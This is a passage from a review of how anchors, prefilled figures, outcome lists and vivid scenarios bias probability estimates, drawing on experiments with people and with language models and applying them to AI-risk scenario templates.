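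The doctors in Brewer and colleagues' study behaved partly as this account predicts. The anchors changed their probability estimates by 30 points but did not change how aggressively they chose to treat the patient. However, *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) found strong evidence against the prediction about resetting. Its 512 participants used a device like a slot machine to generate random numbers from 1 to 1,000, and compared each number with the size in metres of one of 13 objects. They estimated the sizes only after making all 13 comparisons. An anchor of 1,000 still produced estimates about 234 metres higher than an anchor of 1, although twelve other questions on the same scale came in between. The number in the preceding question had little influence.

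Bahník's result also shows that an openly random anchor can have a substantial effect, even if random anchors have weaker effects on average. It suggests that a sample figure in a template may still affect an analyst's estimate for that row after the analyst has filled in several others.

No single account explains everything, but the metastudy's results fit best with adjustment and with accounts in which anchors have more influence when beliefs are vague. They fit selective recall less well. The time limits had no effect, so a longer deadline may not remove anchoring.

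### Sliders, prefilled fields and fifty-fifty

Survey sliders are closer to a template than quiz experiments are, because they display a starting value without requiring participants to compare it with the answer. *Slider bars in multi-device web surveys* (Maineri, Bison and Luijkx, 2021) reports experiments in two surveys of students at the University of Trento, with 6,343 and 4,124 respondents, in which the handle's initial position affected the answers. *Where Should I Start?* describes the common idea of starting the handle at the midpoint, which is assumed to be unbiased. For a probability question, the midpoint is 50%, a very high starting point for a rare catastrophe.

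In six studies, Brucks and Levav (2025), in *Kinesthetic Properties of Response Scales Yield Different Judgments*, found that people who dragged a slider gave answers closer to its starting point than people who clicked a button. People dragging the handle pass each option on the way and pay attention to it. Some participants instead swiped straight to one end, and these people knew their answer right away, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. An analyst with no settled view of AI risk is more likely to stop along the way.

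Estimates do not always move toward a visible number. In another of their studies, Röseler and colleagues asked 290 people to mark the distance between two cities on a line from 0 to 1,300 km, where an arrow showed the anchor. Raising the anchor by 100 km lowered the estimates by about 56 km. The participants had a hint about which side of the arrow the correct answer was on, and many seem to have gone too far in that direction. Template designers who replace a number with a mark on a bar can't assume that the effect will be the same, or even go in the same direction.

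Analysts can leave a prefilled field alone, which makes their answers harder to interpret than answers to a quiz. An untouched 25% might mean that the analyst agreed with it, stopped adjusting at once, or never looked at the row. Unusually many answers exactly equal to the default would suggest that people are accepting it without judgement, whereas anchoring would also shift the answers of people who changed it.

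Even a form with no numbers filled in can suggest what is normal through its answer options. In a German survey that Norbert Schwarz and colleagues published in 1985, 16% of respondents reported watching more than two and a half hours of television a day when that was the highest option. When the options started at two and a half hours and went higher, 38% did. Respondents apparently assumed that the middle of the list showed how much an average person watched. Höhne, Lenzner and colleagues call this the "middle means typical" heuristic in *Re-examining the Middle Means Typical and the Left and Top Means First*. An analyst choosing between 5%, 25%, 50% and 75% for the probability of a catastrophe may similarly infer that sensible answers lie between 25% and 50%. Options of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% might instead suggest a range of 0.1% to 1%.

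Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that some people answer "50%" because they have no idea, as in the phrase "it's fifty-fifty". In later work, they and their colleagues found that an explicit scale from 0 to 100% produced fewer of these answers than an open question. If a fifth of respondents write 50% to mean "I don't know" and the rest average 5%, the overall average rises to 14%. The median would hardly move, so a large gap between the mean and the median is a reason to look at the individual answers.

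### Stated ranges

People's own ranges are usually too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman reviewed studies in which people gave limits that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, but the true value fell outside them about 30% of the time. They suggested that people start from their best estimate and do not move far enough from it in either direction.

The form of the question changes how confident people appear. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, one group estimated the values that a quantity had a 10% or 90% chance of falling below. A second group saw the first group's median values and gave the odds that the true value was higher or lower. Odds consistent with the first group's answers would have been 9 to 1, but the median was 3 to 1. The first group was overconfident, because events to which it had assigned a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. In a survey, people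 can therefore appear much more confident when asked "What cost has a 10% chance of being exceeded?" than when asked "How likely is a cost above $20 billion?"

In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman also found that people's intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been, and that how narrow they were depended heavily on how the researchers asked for them. People were less overconfident when asked separately for the lower and upper limits than when asked for a single range. Karger and colleagues' questions about the 10th and 90th percentiles are closer to asking for the limits separately.

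Anchors affect ranges as well as central values. Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024), in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, asked 732 people for whole probability distributions and found that an anchor changed their average, spread and asymmetry. A range can also be an anchor. *The Interval Anchoring Effect* reports four experiments that found no significant difference between the effects of a range and a single number. Replacing "25%" with "5–45%" in a worked example is therefore unlikely to make the example neutral.

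If people's intervals for training costs are all too narrow, a wide default range could still contain the true cost more often than their own ranges do. But the default would be equally wide for a cost that experts know well and one they can barely guess, so readers couldn't use it to judge which is more uncertain. When the range is around the probability of a single event, nobody can check whether it contains the true probability, because one outcome can't show whether that probability was between 5% and 45%.

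### How far the results apply to AI risk

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers and participants who had no professional interest in them. Expertise and a feeling of knowing the subject can reduce anchoring, and an analyst can spend weeks on an assessment. Template users also don't usually have to judge whether the true probability is above or below the sample figure. These differences suggest that anchoring is weaker in risk assessment than in the laboratory.

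Other differences suggest stronger anchoring. A number in an official template looks relevant, and the metastudy found stronger anchoring with more informative anchors. Analysts also have no known answer against which to check their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the results from the doctors and the nuclear-war respondents show that neither professional training nor concern about the subject reliably prevents anchoring. Employers can't easily solve this by hiring resistant analysts. Röseler, Weber and colleagues analyzed more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that most tests of individual susceptibility had very low reliability.

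Moving towards a template's number can be reasonable. If a careful team produced last year's 25%, a new analyst should give it some weight, as they would a colleague's estimate. The move is a bias if the number was only a placeholder, or if the analyst counts it as new evidence when last year's team had also copied it.

The ratios in the experiments above run from about 0.2 to 0.5. At those rates, changing a sample figure from 10% to 25% would raise an analyst's answer by 3 to 7 points. The shift would probably be smaller for an expert who knows that the figure is a placeholder, but even one point would matter when the evidence supports an estimate of 1%. The doctors' unchanged treatment choices offer limited reassurance, because a doctor can look at the patient again before deciding, whereas a weighted sum of scenarios uses only the numbers.

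An organisation could test for anchoring by randomly varying the sample figure among its own staff. It would need about 24 analysts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the meta-analytic average at the 5% significance level. Detecting an effect half that size would require about 93 in each group, which is more than most AI risk teams employ.

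## Experiments on people: dividing and imagining the future

A template without numbers can still influence an analyst through its list of outcomes. The classic evidence comes from *Fault Trees* (1978), in which Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a *fault tree*, a diagram of a failure's possible causes, for a car that won't start. It had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch. Some received a tree that omitted three of the named branches. The omitted causes still stop cars from starting, so these participants should have added the full share of those branches to "all other problems".

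| Missing branches | Correct share for "all other problems" | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |

The "correct" shares are those that match the answers of people who saw the full tree. Participants moved only 16% of the missing branches' share to "all other problems" in one case and 28% in the other, and gave the rest to the remaining branches. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43% when the diagram left out the starting system, ignition and vandalism. Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure for "all other problems" still rose only about half as much as it should have. Drawing a cause as two branches instead of one also made it seem more important.

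An AI risk table with rows for misuse, accidents and "other" has the same weakness. If it omits a danger that accounts for 30% of the total risk, and analysts react as these participants did, they will add only 5 to 8 points to "other" and assign the rest to misuse and accidents.

The reason people do this is less clear. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of causes they can't see. They may count a missing cause under a visible branch, such as treating a broken ignition coil as an "other engine problem". Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The researchers varied how credible the tree's origin seemed, and separately observed which causes participants thought of and how participants sorted them. Russo and Kolzow concluded that failing to think of causes was the general problem,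 and that ambiguous branches could add to it.

Fox and Clemen argued in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that such explanations cannot account for the whole effect, and proposed that people start from an even split over the rows. The difference matters for template design because a reminder to think about unlisted dangers should help a lot if the trouble is memory. But if people start from an even split, an analyst could remember every unlisted danger and still give "other" roughly one row's share of the probability.

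### One question with two possible lists

The wording of a question can suggest a set of outcomes without listing them. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked two groups the same question in different words. One group estimated the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, a wording that suggests two possibilities, hotter or not, and an ignorance prior of one half. The other group estimated the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities and a prior of one seventh.

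Ninety-four people answered three questions of this kind. With the yes-or-no wording, 19% of the answers were one half, and another 19% matched the ignorance prior for the longer list. With the wording that suggested the longer list, 8% were one half and 49% matched that prior.

To check that the second wording didn't simply lower people's answers, Fox and Rottenstreich asked 42 people whether the warmest day of the week would fall on a weekday. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so counting days should now raise the answer above one half. The average answer was 61% with the yes-or-no wording and 72% with the second.

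Relevant information did not remove the effect. Another 73 people read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant, K.T., and knew that the company would hire 10 of its 100 applicants. The median estimate of K.T.'s chances was 40% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23% when it suggested a comparison with the other applicants.

The samples were small and the published descriptions brief, so the experiments needed repeating. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated them with 603 Americans after reviewers had approved the plan. Each participant answered every question with the same type of wording. The last column of the table below shows the difference between the two average answers divided by the difference between the two ignorance priors. In the linear model, that ratio is the weight on the form, 1 − w.

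| Question | Ignorance priors | Average answers | Weight on the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Sunday be the hottest day? | 50% or 14% | 31.9% and 26.7% | 0.15 |
| Will Michigan win the lacrosse scoring title? | 50% or 14% | 27.7% and 25.1% | 0.08 |
| Will IBM's share price rise most in the Dow Jones index? | 50% or 3% | 19.8% and 18.0% | 0.04 |
| Will the warmest day be a weekday? | 50% or 71% | 56.8% and 66.9% | 0.47 |
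| Will K.T. get a job offer? | 50% or 10% | 59.9% and 47.5% | 0.31 |

Ding and Feldman found clear support for the effect in both weather questions and the job question. The lacrosse result was weaker, since only one of their two main tests detected a difference. The share-price question showed no reliable effect. Among participants who answered it first, the averages were further apart, at 21.9% and 13.9%, but the two tests again gave conflicting results, and the researchers thought question order probably mattered very little.

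Ding and Feldman also compared eleven effect sizes with the 2003 originals. One was consistent with the earlier figure, seven were smaller and three showed no clear sign of an effect. They suggest that the bias may be weaker in financial questions than in everyday ones, but this is mostly a guess because it rests on only two financial questions, both about the same share.

In the other financial question, participants chose between $10 for certain and $50 if IBM's shares rose most that day. The bet is worth more than $10 on average only if its chance of winning is above 20%. In the original experiment, 23% took the bet with the yes-or-no wording and 11% with the other. In the replication the figures were 21% and 24%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The original experiment paid out on some of the choices, but the replication did not. The wording had barely changed people's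 probabilities for IBM, so there was little effect to carry over into the choice, and the result doesn't show that wording changes probabilities but not decisions.

The small weights for Sunday and IBM may also understate how strongly people lean towards an even split. A third of those who got the yes-or-no question about Sunday still answered within five points of one seventh, so many of them may have counted the days for themselves. The wording can't change the answers of people who ignore the list of outcomes it suggests. The list is harder to ignore in a printed table, because the rows are in front of the analyst and each needs a number.

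Ding and Feldman also checked coherence by asking for the probability that each event would not happen. The average estimates of K.T.'s chances of getting and not getting an offer were 59.9% and 41.0% with one wording, and 47.5% and 50.5% with the other. Both pairs add up to about 100%, but the estimated chance of getting an offer differs by 12 points between them. Of the ten pairs, only the one for the share-price question clearly did not add up to about 100%.

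### Ranges, knowledge and markets

Ranges could in principle avoid this problem. Someone who can't tell whether the Sunday question has two possible outcomes or seven could answer "14% to 50%". In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, Smithson and Segale found that some people widened their ranges like this when the suggested list conflicted with the correct one. They concluded that ranges may work better than single numbers when information about the list conflicts, although people's lower and upper limits still shifted with the list.

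Readers of a risk assessment will probably take the wider range as doubt about AI, but its width reflects doubt about how to divide up the question. If an editor settled the list of outcomes, the range could shrink without anyone having learned anything about the risk.

Knowledge of the subject helps more consistently. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports an experiment with shortened fault trees in which people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not fully adjust for the missing branches. Fox and Clemen found the bias in top decision analysts, who know how to structure a probability question but don't necessarily know the subject.

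In *Between Ignorance and Truth* (2006), Kelly See, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed participants a series of objects, such as coloured shapes, whose features appeared with different frequencies, and then asked them to judge how likely each feature was. The answers fell between the observed frequency and the ignorance prior, which is an even split across the values the feature could take. People who felt surer of what they had learned showed less bias, but not when the experimenters made the even split especially noticeable. The list of possible values affected people only when they stated their probabilities, and did not need to be noticeable while they were learning. An analyst who studies the evidence for a month before opening the template may therefore still be influenced by its rows.

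AI forecasters can learn frequencies this way for benchmark results but not for catastrophes, so the bias could be strongest on the questions where a wrong estimate matters most.

Competition between forecasters doesn't reliably remove this bias either. In *How Psychological Framing Affects Economic Market Prices in the Lab and Field* (2013), Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer and colleagues studied prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price works as a probability. They reported that splitting an outcome into separate contracts raised its total price in a laboratory market and in a field experiment on basketball and football that lasted several weeks. Data from betting on horse races and economic statistics suggested the same effect. Traders could have profited by correcting the prices, but they only partly did so.

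### Why a detailed description seems likelier

A scenario usually has a story as well as a row in a table, and the story can raise its probability too. The leading account is *support theory*, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has some *support*, meaning the strength of the evidence that a person can bring to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

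P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for description A. When someone *unpacks* an event, by replacing a general description with a list of its parts, the parts together usually have at least as much support as the general description had:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Suppose an analyst assigns a support of 2 to "an AI catastrophe" and 8 to "no AI catastrophe". The analyst then gives the catastrophe a probability of 2/10, or 20%. If the question is instead worded as "a catastrophe through misuse or through loss of control", and each part has a support of 1.5, the answer becomes 3/11, or 27%. The analyst has learned nothing, since "catastrophe" already included both parts.

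Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. Students judged that 58% of deaths were from natural causes. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three averages totaled 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%.

Doctors do the same when they judge a patient's prospects. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Donald Redelmeier and colleagues described a man with chest pain to 52 physicians and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. The patient could die in hospital, die within a year of leaving it, survive for between one and ten years, or live more than ten years. Exactly one of these had to happen, but the average probabilities were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. If a research institute asked four teams to assess one AI scenario each,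 it could easily get a similar total.

Support theory also explains why the probabilities people give to opposites, such as K.T.'s offer and rejection, add up to 100%. When there are only two descriptions, they split all the support between them. Inflated totals appear when people judge three or more outcomes separately, because they compare each outcome with a vague "anything else" and give that alternative too little support.

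An even split would also produce inflated totals. Each physician answered a yes-or-no question, which has an ignorance prior of 50%, and four of those add up to 200%. We therefore can't tell from the 164% total which process was at work. The Sunday questions fit the even split better, because neither wording mentions a possibility that the other leaves out.

Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004), in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, found that naming unusual examples of an event could lower the probability people gave it, a result that is harder to explain by an even split. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from "disease", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. The named diseases seem to draw attention away from the common ones. An assessor who illustrates "AI catastrophe"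 with three unusual examples might therefore lower readers' estimates. The direction of the effect depends on whether the examples are easy to believe.

### Imagining an outcome

People who imagine an event in detail often come to think it more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did. Neither group had received information about the candidates that could justify the difference.

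The effect depends on how easily people can imagine the event. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease. Some read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Compared with students who only read the same list, those who imagined the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who struggled to imagine the vague ones thought they were less likely to. A story about AI-written phishing emails might therefore make them seem more probable, while a story about an unfamiliar kind of machine intelligence might make it seem less so.

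Professional forecasters also give an event a higher probability when a story explains it. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked people at a forecasting conference to estimate the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union the following year. The average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, and gave 0.47%. The combination can't be more likely than the break, because it includes the break. But the invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the estimate more than three times as high.

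A long AI scenario can gain credibility in the same way, because adding a step that explains the next one tends to make the whole story more convincing, even though it makes the story less probable. Good scenario writers work hard to make their scenarios plausible, which is likely to make the problem worse.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenarios on people who forecast politics for a living. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which draws on about twenty years of research into experts' predictions. The experts considered detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan, such as how Quebec might leave Canada, and judged how likely the outcomes were. Afterward, their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 1. Working through the scenarios had made many futures seem more likely, and the experts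 had not lowered their probabilities for the others to compensate.

Tetlock divided his forecasters into hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and hold them tentatively. Foxes forecast more accurately in the rest of his research, but scenarios inflated their probability estimates more than those of hedgehogs. Foxes can see how nearly any story might come true and give each some credit, while hedgehogs tend to dismiss stories that contradict their big idea.

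An editor might scale the numbers back to a total of 100%, but this doesn't restore the original judgement. Suppose an expert starts with 10% for collapse, 60% for muddling through and 30% for reform. After reading vivid stories about collapse and reform, the expert writes 25%, 60% and 45%, a total of 130%. Rescaling gives 19%, 46% and 35%. The numbers now add up, but collapse has almost doubled and muddling through has lost 14 points because the expert read vivid stories only about the other two outcomes.

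### When scenarios improve a judgement

Defenders of scenarios accept that stories make the events they describe seem more likely, and some think this is useful. Paul Schoemaker, a scholar of scenario planning, argued in the 1990s that scenarios use one bias to offset another. Managers are usually too confident in the future they expect, and a detailed story about a different future reduces some of that confidence by making the other future seem more likely than it is.

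Experiments support part of this defence. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980) that people judged their own accuracy better after writing down reasons why their chosen answer might be wrong. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) found that explaining how a different outcome could happen also reduced bias, but only if people found the alternative plausible.

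Even a plausible pessimistic scenario can fail to make people's predictions less optimistic. Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000) asked people to predict when they would finish a task, and had some of them describe how it might go badly. Their predictions remained about as optimistic as before, apparently because they didn't expect those problems to happen to them. A company that writes a pessimistic scenario about its own AI product may likewise dismiss the risks it describes.

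Whether lowering confidence helps also depends on how confident someone was to begin with. If the evidence supports a 70% probability for one AI future, an expert who moves from 90% to 75% after a scenario exercise cuts the expected Brier penalty from the error from 0.04 to 0.0025. A colleague who moves from the correct 70% to 55% after hearing the same stories raises it from 0 to 0.0225. The first expert resembles Tetlock's hedgehogs, who are hard to move with stories, and the second resembles his foxes, who are easy to move. The exercise may therefore do least for the overconfident experts it is meant to help.

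Scenarios are most useful when a group has settled on one future and needs to notice a plausible alternative, and least useful when someone gives each story a separate probability. An analyst who writes down a probability after reading each of the ten endings of the Centre for Future Generations' AI stories is repeating Tetlock's exercise, and should expect the total to be well above 100%.

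## Experiments on language models

Language models now do some of the work that people did in these experiments. They read a description of a possible future and state a probability for it. A model divides text into *tokens*, short pieces such as a word or a few digits, and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. It writes "25%" the same way it writes any other phrase, by picking one token after another.

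When a language model estimates a risk, the probability it writes is different from its chance of writing that answer. Suppose a model asked about some catastrophe has a 40% chance of writing "5%", a 35% chance of writing "10%" and a 25% chance of writing "25%" (invented figures). Its average answer is about 12%, but a reader who asks once sees only one of the three numbers.

Anything in the prompt, the text the model receives, can change these chances. Developers use this deliberately when they put worked examples in a prompt, which is called *few-shot prompting*. The model tends to continue the pattern, which is useful when the pattern is a layout. But a worked example of a scenario table also contains specific numbers, and a sample row such as "Pessimistic: 25%" can make the same row more likely in the next table.

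A default probability in a template could well influence a model's answer more than an unrelated number, such as a date in a news article. The default appears exactly where the model has to write its answer, the surrounding instructions tell the model to use that form, and developers train models to follow instructions. The same template also enters the prompt for every page, so it would shift the estimates on every page in the same direction, whereas a hundred human analysts would pay it varying amounts of attention.

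### Numbers that should not matter

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) tested six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, with questions modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's, such as what percentage of United Nations members are Asian countries. Each prompt began with an arbitrary number, 10 or 65, and the question of whether the true figure was higher or lower. Valencia-Clavijo calculated how likely the model was to write each answer from "0%" to "100%", rather than collecting written answers, and then averaged the answers using those likelihoods as weights.

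The high anchor usually raised the models' average answer. The median shift across the six models was 7.2 percentage points, or 0.13 points for each point of difference between the high and low anchors, compared with 0.36 for Tversky and Kahneman's participants. The comparison is rough, because the people answered one question and the models answered five different ones. The shifts varied a lot, and Llama-2-7B's answers sometimes moved away from the anchor. All six models are very small by current standards.

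The study also tested a method for tracing an answer back to parts of the prompt. The method deleted the parts in every combination and measured how much the anchor contributed to the score of each possible answer. In GPT-Neo-125M, a higher anchor often raised the estimate while the anchor's average contribution fell. An auditor using such a method could therefore miss a template's influence.

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) examined the internal workings of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took 100 questions from a collection of anchoring experiments and gave each one nine possible answers, including the correct value, a low anchor and a high anchor. Some prompts began with a sentence about a slot machine that showed one of the two anchors. In the control prompts, a string of Xs replaced the number. The table shows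 how far the average answer moved, as a share of the distance between the lowest and highest options. "Instruct" marks the versions that developers trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | After the low anchor | After the high anchor | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −11% | +13% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −14% | +20% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4% | +4% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −6% | +2% | 9% |

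The total gap is roughly comparable to the ratios of 0.2 to 0.5 in the experiments on people. But the slot-machine sentence only mentioned the number, and people show little or no anchoring on numbers they never compare with the answer. So the Qwen models were probably more sensitive than people would be in the same situation, possibly because the anchor was also one of the answer options. A template's sample figure is always a possible answer too.

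Owusu and colleagues compared the model's internal score for the correct option with its score for the anchor option to find out where the effect arises. In the base Qwen model, a high anchor typically cut the odds of the correct option against the anchor option about tenfold. In the base Llama model, it cut them by about a quarter. The anchor therefore changes the ranking of the answers before the model writes anything, so the effect isn't just noise from token sampling.

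The researchers then treated each model as a network of components joined by connections, and ranked both by their contribution to this change. They kept the highest-ranked connections as they were in the control run, replaced everything else with values from the anchored run, and measured how much of the correct option's lead remained. A score of 1 means that even a very small set of connections preserves the whole lead. The best method for ranking connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97, while methods that ranked whole components scored between 0.36 and 0.71. Low and high anchors affected each model through nearly the same layers, but further training to follow instructions changed which connections mattered most, so a fix designed for one version of a model might not work on the next.

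### Do reasoning models resist anchors?

A *reasoning model* works through intermediate steps before it answers, so it may identify a number as irrelevant. Researchers have reported conflicting results on whether this reduces anchoring. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, found the weakest anchoring in reasoning models, though it was not negligible. Most of the models they tested were at least as susceptible as people, for whom they give a typical ratio of 0.4 to 0.6.

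Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found that hints consistently biased the answers of stronger models. They compared the answers GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave after high and low hints. If the hints had no effect, the answer after the high hint should have been lower than the answer after the low hint in about half of the 162 comparisons, but this happened in only 11. Telling the stronger models to reason step by step or to ignore the hint did not eliminate the bias.

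These findings conflict less than they seem to. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were strong models for their time, so Lou and Sun's results show that strength alone was not enough to prevent anchoring. But neither was a reasoning model, so the results provide little evidence about models trained to reason.

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested more recent models and separated two kinds of anchor that earlier studies often mixed. The experiment used 50 factual questions with positive numerical answers. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. Some prompts said that the number came from an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the answer was higher or lower. Others attributed the same number to a reliable reference source.

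Jhang's index is 0 if the anchor has no influence and 1 if the answers rise in proportion to the anchor. An index of 0.49 means that answers are about 49% larger after the high anchor than after the low one.

| Model | Random anchor | "Reliable" anchor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | 0.03 | 0.01 |
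| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning switched off | 0.95 | −0.37 |

The random anchor had almost no effect on GPT-6.1 Sol or Sonnet 5.5, but the "reliable" anchor moved their answers nearly half as far as it could have. Qwen3-8B shows the opposite pattern, although its results are very uncertain. The 95% interval for its estimate of 0.95 runs from −0.20 to 2.24, and Jhang reports the estimate only as a description. The interval for gpt-oss-120b's estimate of 0.04 is also wide, from −0.92 to 0.97, so that model may not be resistant to anchoring at all.

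In Gemini 3.8 Flash, the "reliable" anchor had less influence at higher reasoning effort. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two intervals overlap and Jhang collected part of the high-effort data later and on a different schedule.

The stronger models were also more likely to answer correctly without an anchor. In a trial without anchors, GPT-6.1 Sol was right 80% of the time and Sonnet 5.5 was right 70% of the time, compared with 15% for Qwen3-8B. A model that can recall the answer doesn't need an anchor. In earlier work, Owusu and Feldman found that confident models could resist anchors even when they were wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. The probability of an AI catastrophe is not a known fact that a model can recall, so resistance to anchors on factual questions may not carry over to estimates of that probability.

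Recall did not fully protect the models from the "reliable" anchor either. If the main questions were about as familiar as those in the trial, Sonnet 5.5 could recall the right answer to 70% of them. Even if its answers to the other 30% had followed the anchor completely, the index would have been only 0.30, below the observed 0.49, so the anchor must have shifted some answers that the model would otherwise have got right.

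### Defaults, labels and advice

A template's figure is a number seen beforehand, but it may also be already filled in, look like the current position, and read as a recommendation. Jhang separated these three influences in a second experiment. The models read descriptions of 32 everyday decisions between two options, on matters such as software settings and insurance add-ons, and gave the probability that one option was better for the person concerned. In different versions of the prompt, one option was the status quo, was preselected as the default, or was recommended by an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances. The prompts stated that the status quo and the default had been chosen at random and that switching cost nothing.

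Making an option the default instead of its rival changed its average probability by less than two percentage points in every model. The change was zero for GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The status quo label also changed the probability by less than two points. Advice changed it by 50 to 72 points.

None of the planned tests confirmed an effect of the default or the status quo label. Jhang points out that this does not prove there was no effect. The interval for the default's effect on Qwen3-8B runs from about −9 to +7 points, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. For the strongest models, however, it is fairly clear that a default they knew to be random had little or no influence on their answers.

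This result doesn't show that scenario templates are harmless. The default in the experiment was a preselected option, not a prefilled probability, and the prompt labeled it as arbitrary. Style guides, such as those for the Longterm Wiki, don't usually label their examples that way. They describe how a good page should look, so their examples are more like the "reliable" anchor or the adviser's recommendation than a random default. It is sensible for a model to follow an adviser who knows the circumstances, but not to give the same weight to a figure that somebody typed in to show where a number goes.

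If a sample figure influenced a probability as strongly as the "reliable" anchor influenced GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 (an index of about 0.45), changing the sample from 10% to 25% would raise the model's answer by half, for instance from 4% to 6%. With the index of 0.02 that Sonnet 5.5 had for random anchors, the answer would rise only from 4% to about 4.1%. This calculation is only illustrative, because Jhang measured the effects on factual quantities, not on probabilities of future events. The difference does suggest a simple precaution, which is to state in the template that the sample figures are arbitrary.

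### Asking for several numbers

To reduce anchoring on a single figure, Jhang had the models give five estimates, each with a weight, and took the weighted average. In one case, GPT-6.1 Sol had put a statement's probability at 2%. When asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with most of the weight on 1% and 2%, and the weighted average was 1.9%.

The method did not reliably reduce anchoring. With five estimates, Qwen3-8B's index for random anchors fell from 0.95 to 0.34, but the data are too noisy to rule out an increase. The index for gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.04 to 0.20. The "reliable" anchor gained influence in all six configurations, but the increase was clearly above zero in only three. Advice lost influence in most models, and its effect on gpt-oss-120b fell from 50 points to 27.

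Follow-up tests on four other model configurations used problems whose answers could be calculated. Some required the model to update a probability using evidence. Others described the same facts in terms of either successes or failures. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| What the model had to give | Updating problems | Success-or-failure problems |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.1 | 7.9 |
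| Arithmetic steps, then one number | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 | 2.1 |

Asking for weights raised the error by 2.8 points on the first kind of problem and by 2.1 on the second. When Jhang ignored the weights on the same estimates, the error changed by only about 0.05 points, so the averaging didn't cause the increase. The request for weights seems to have led the models to produce worse estimates. On the second kind of problem, weighted estimates were still more accurate than a single number, but one model, Gemma 4 26B, accounted for most of that gain.

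Working through the arithmetic nearly eliminated the errors. It should help a model calculate the weighted sum that turns scenario weights into a total risk, but it can't help the model judge how likely a scenario is, because there is no formula for that.

Another of Jhang's tests is closer to a scenario table. The same four models assigned probabilities to three options, exactly one of which had to be true. Their average error was 8.7 points when the prompt required the numbers to total 100%, 7.4 when the prompt dropped this requirement and Jhang rescaled the answers afterwards, and 7.0 when the models judged each option in a separate conversation. The improvement from dropping the requirement was small but statistically significant, though the models did not clearly become better at picking the most likely option. The separate answers totalled 100.3% on average, compared with 164% for the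 doctors' separate judgements in Redelmeier's experiment. However, Jhang's problems had calculable answers, so the models had much less room for vague judgement than the doctors did.

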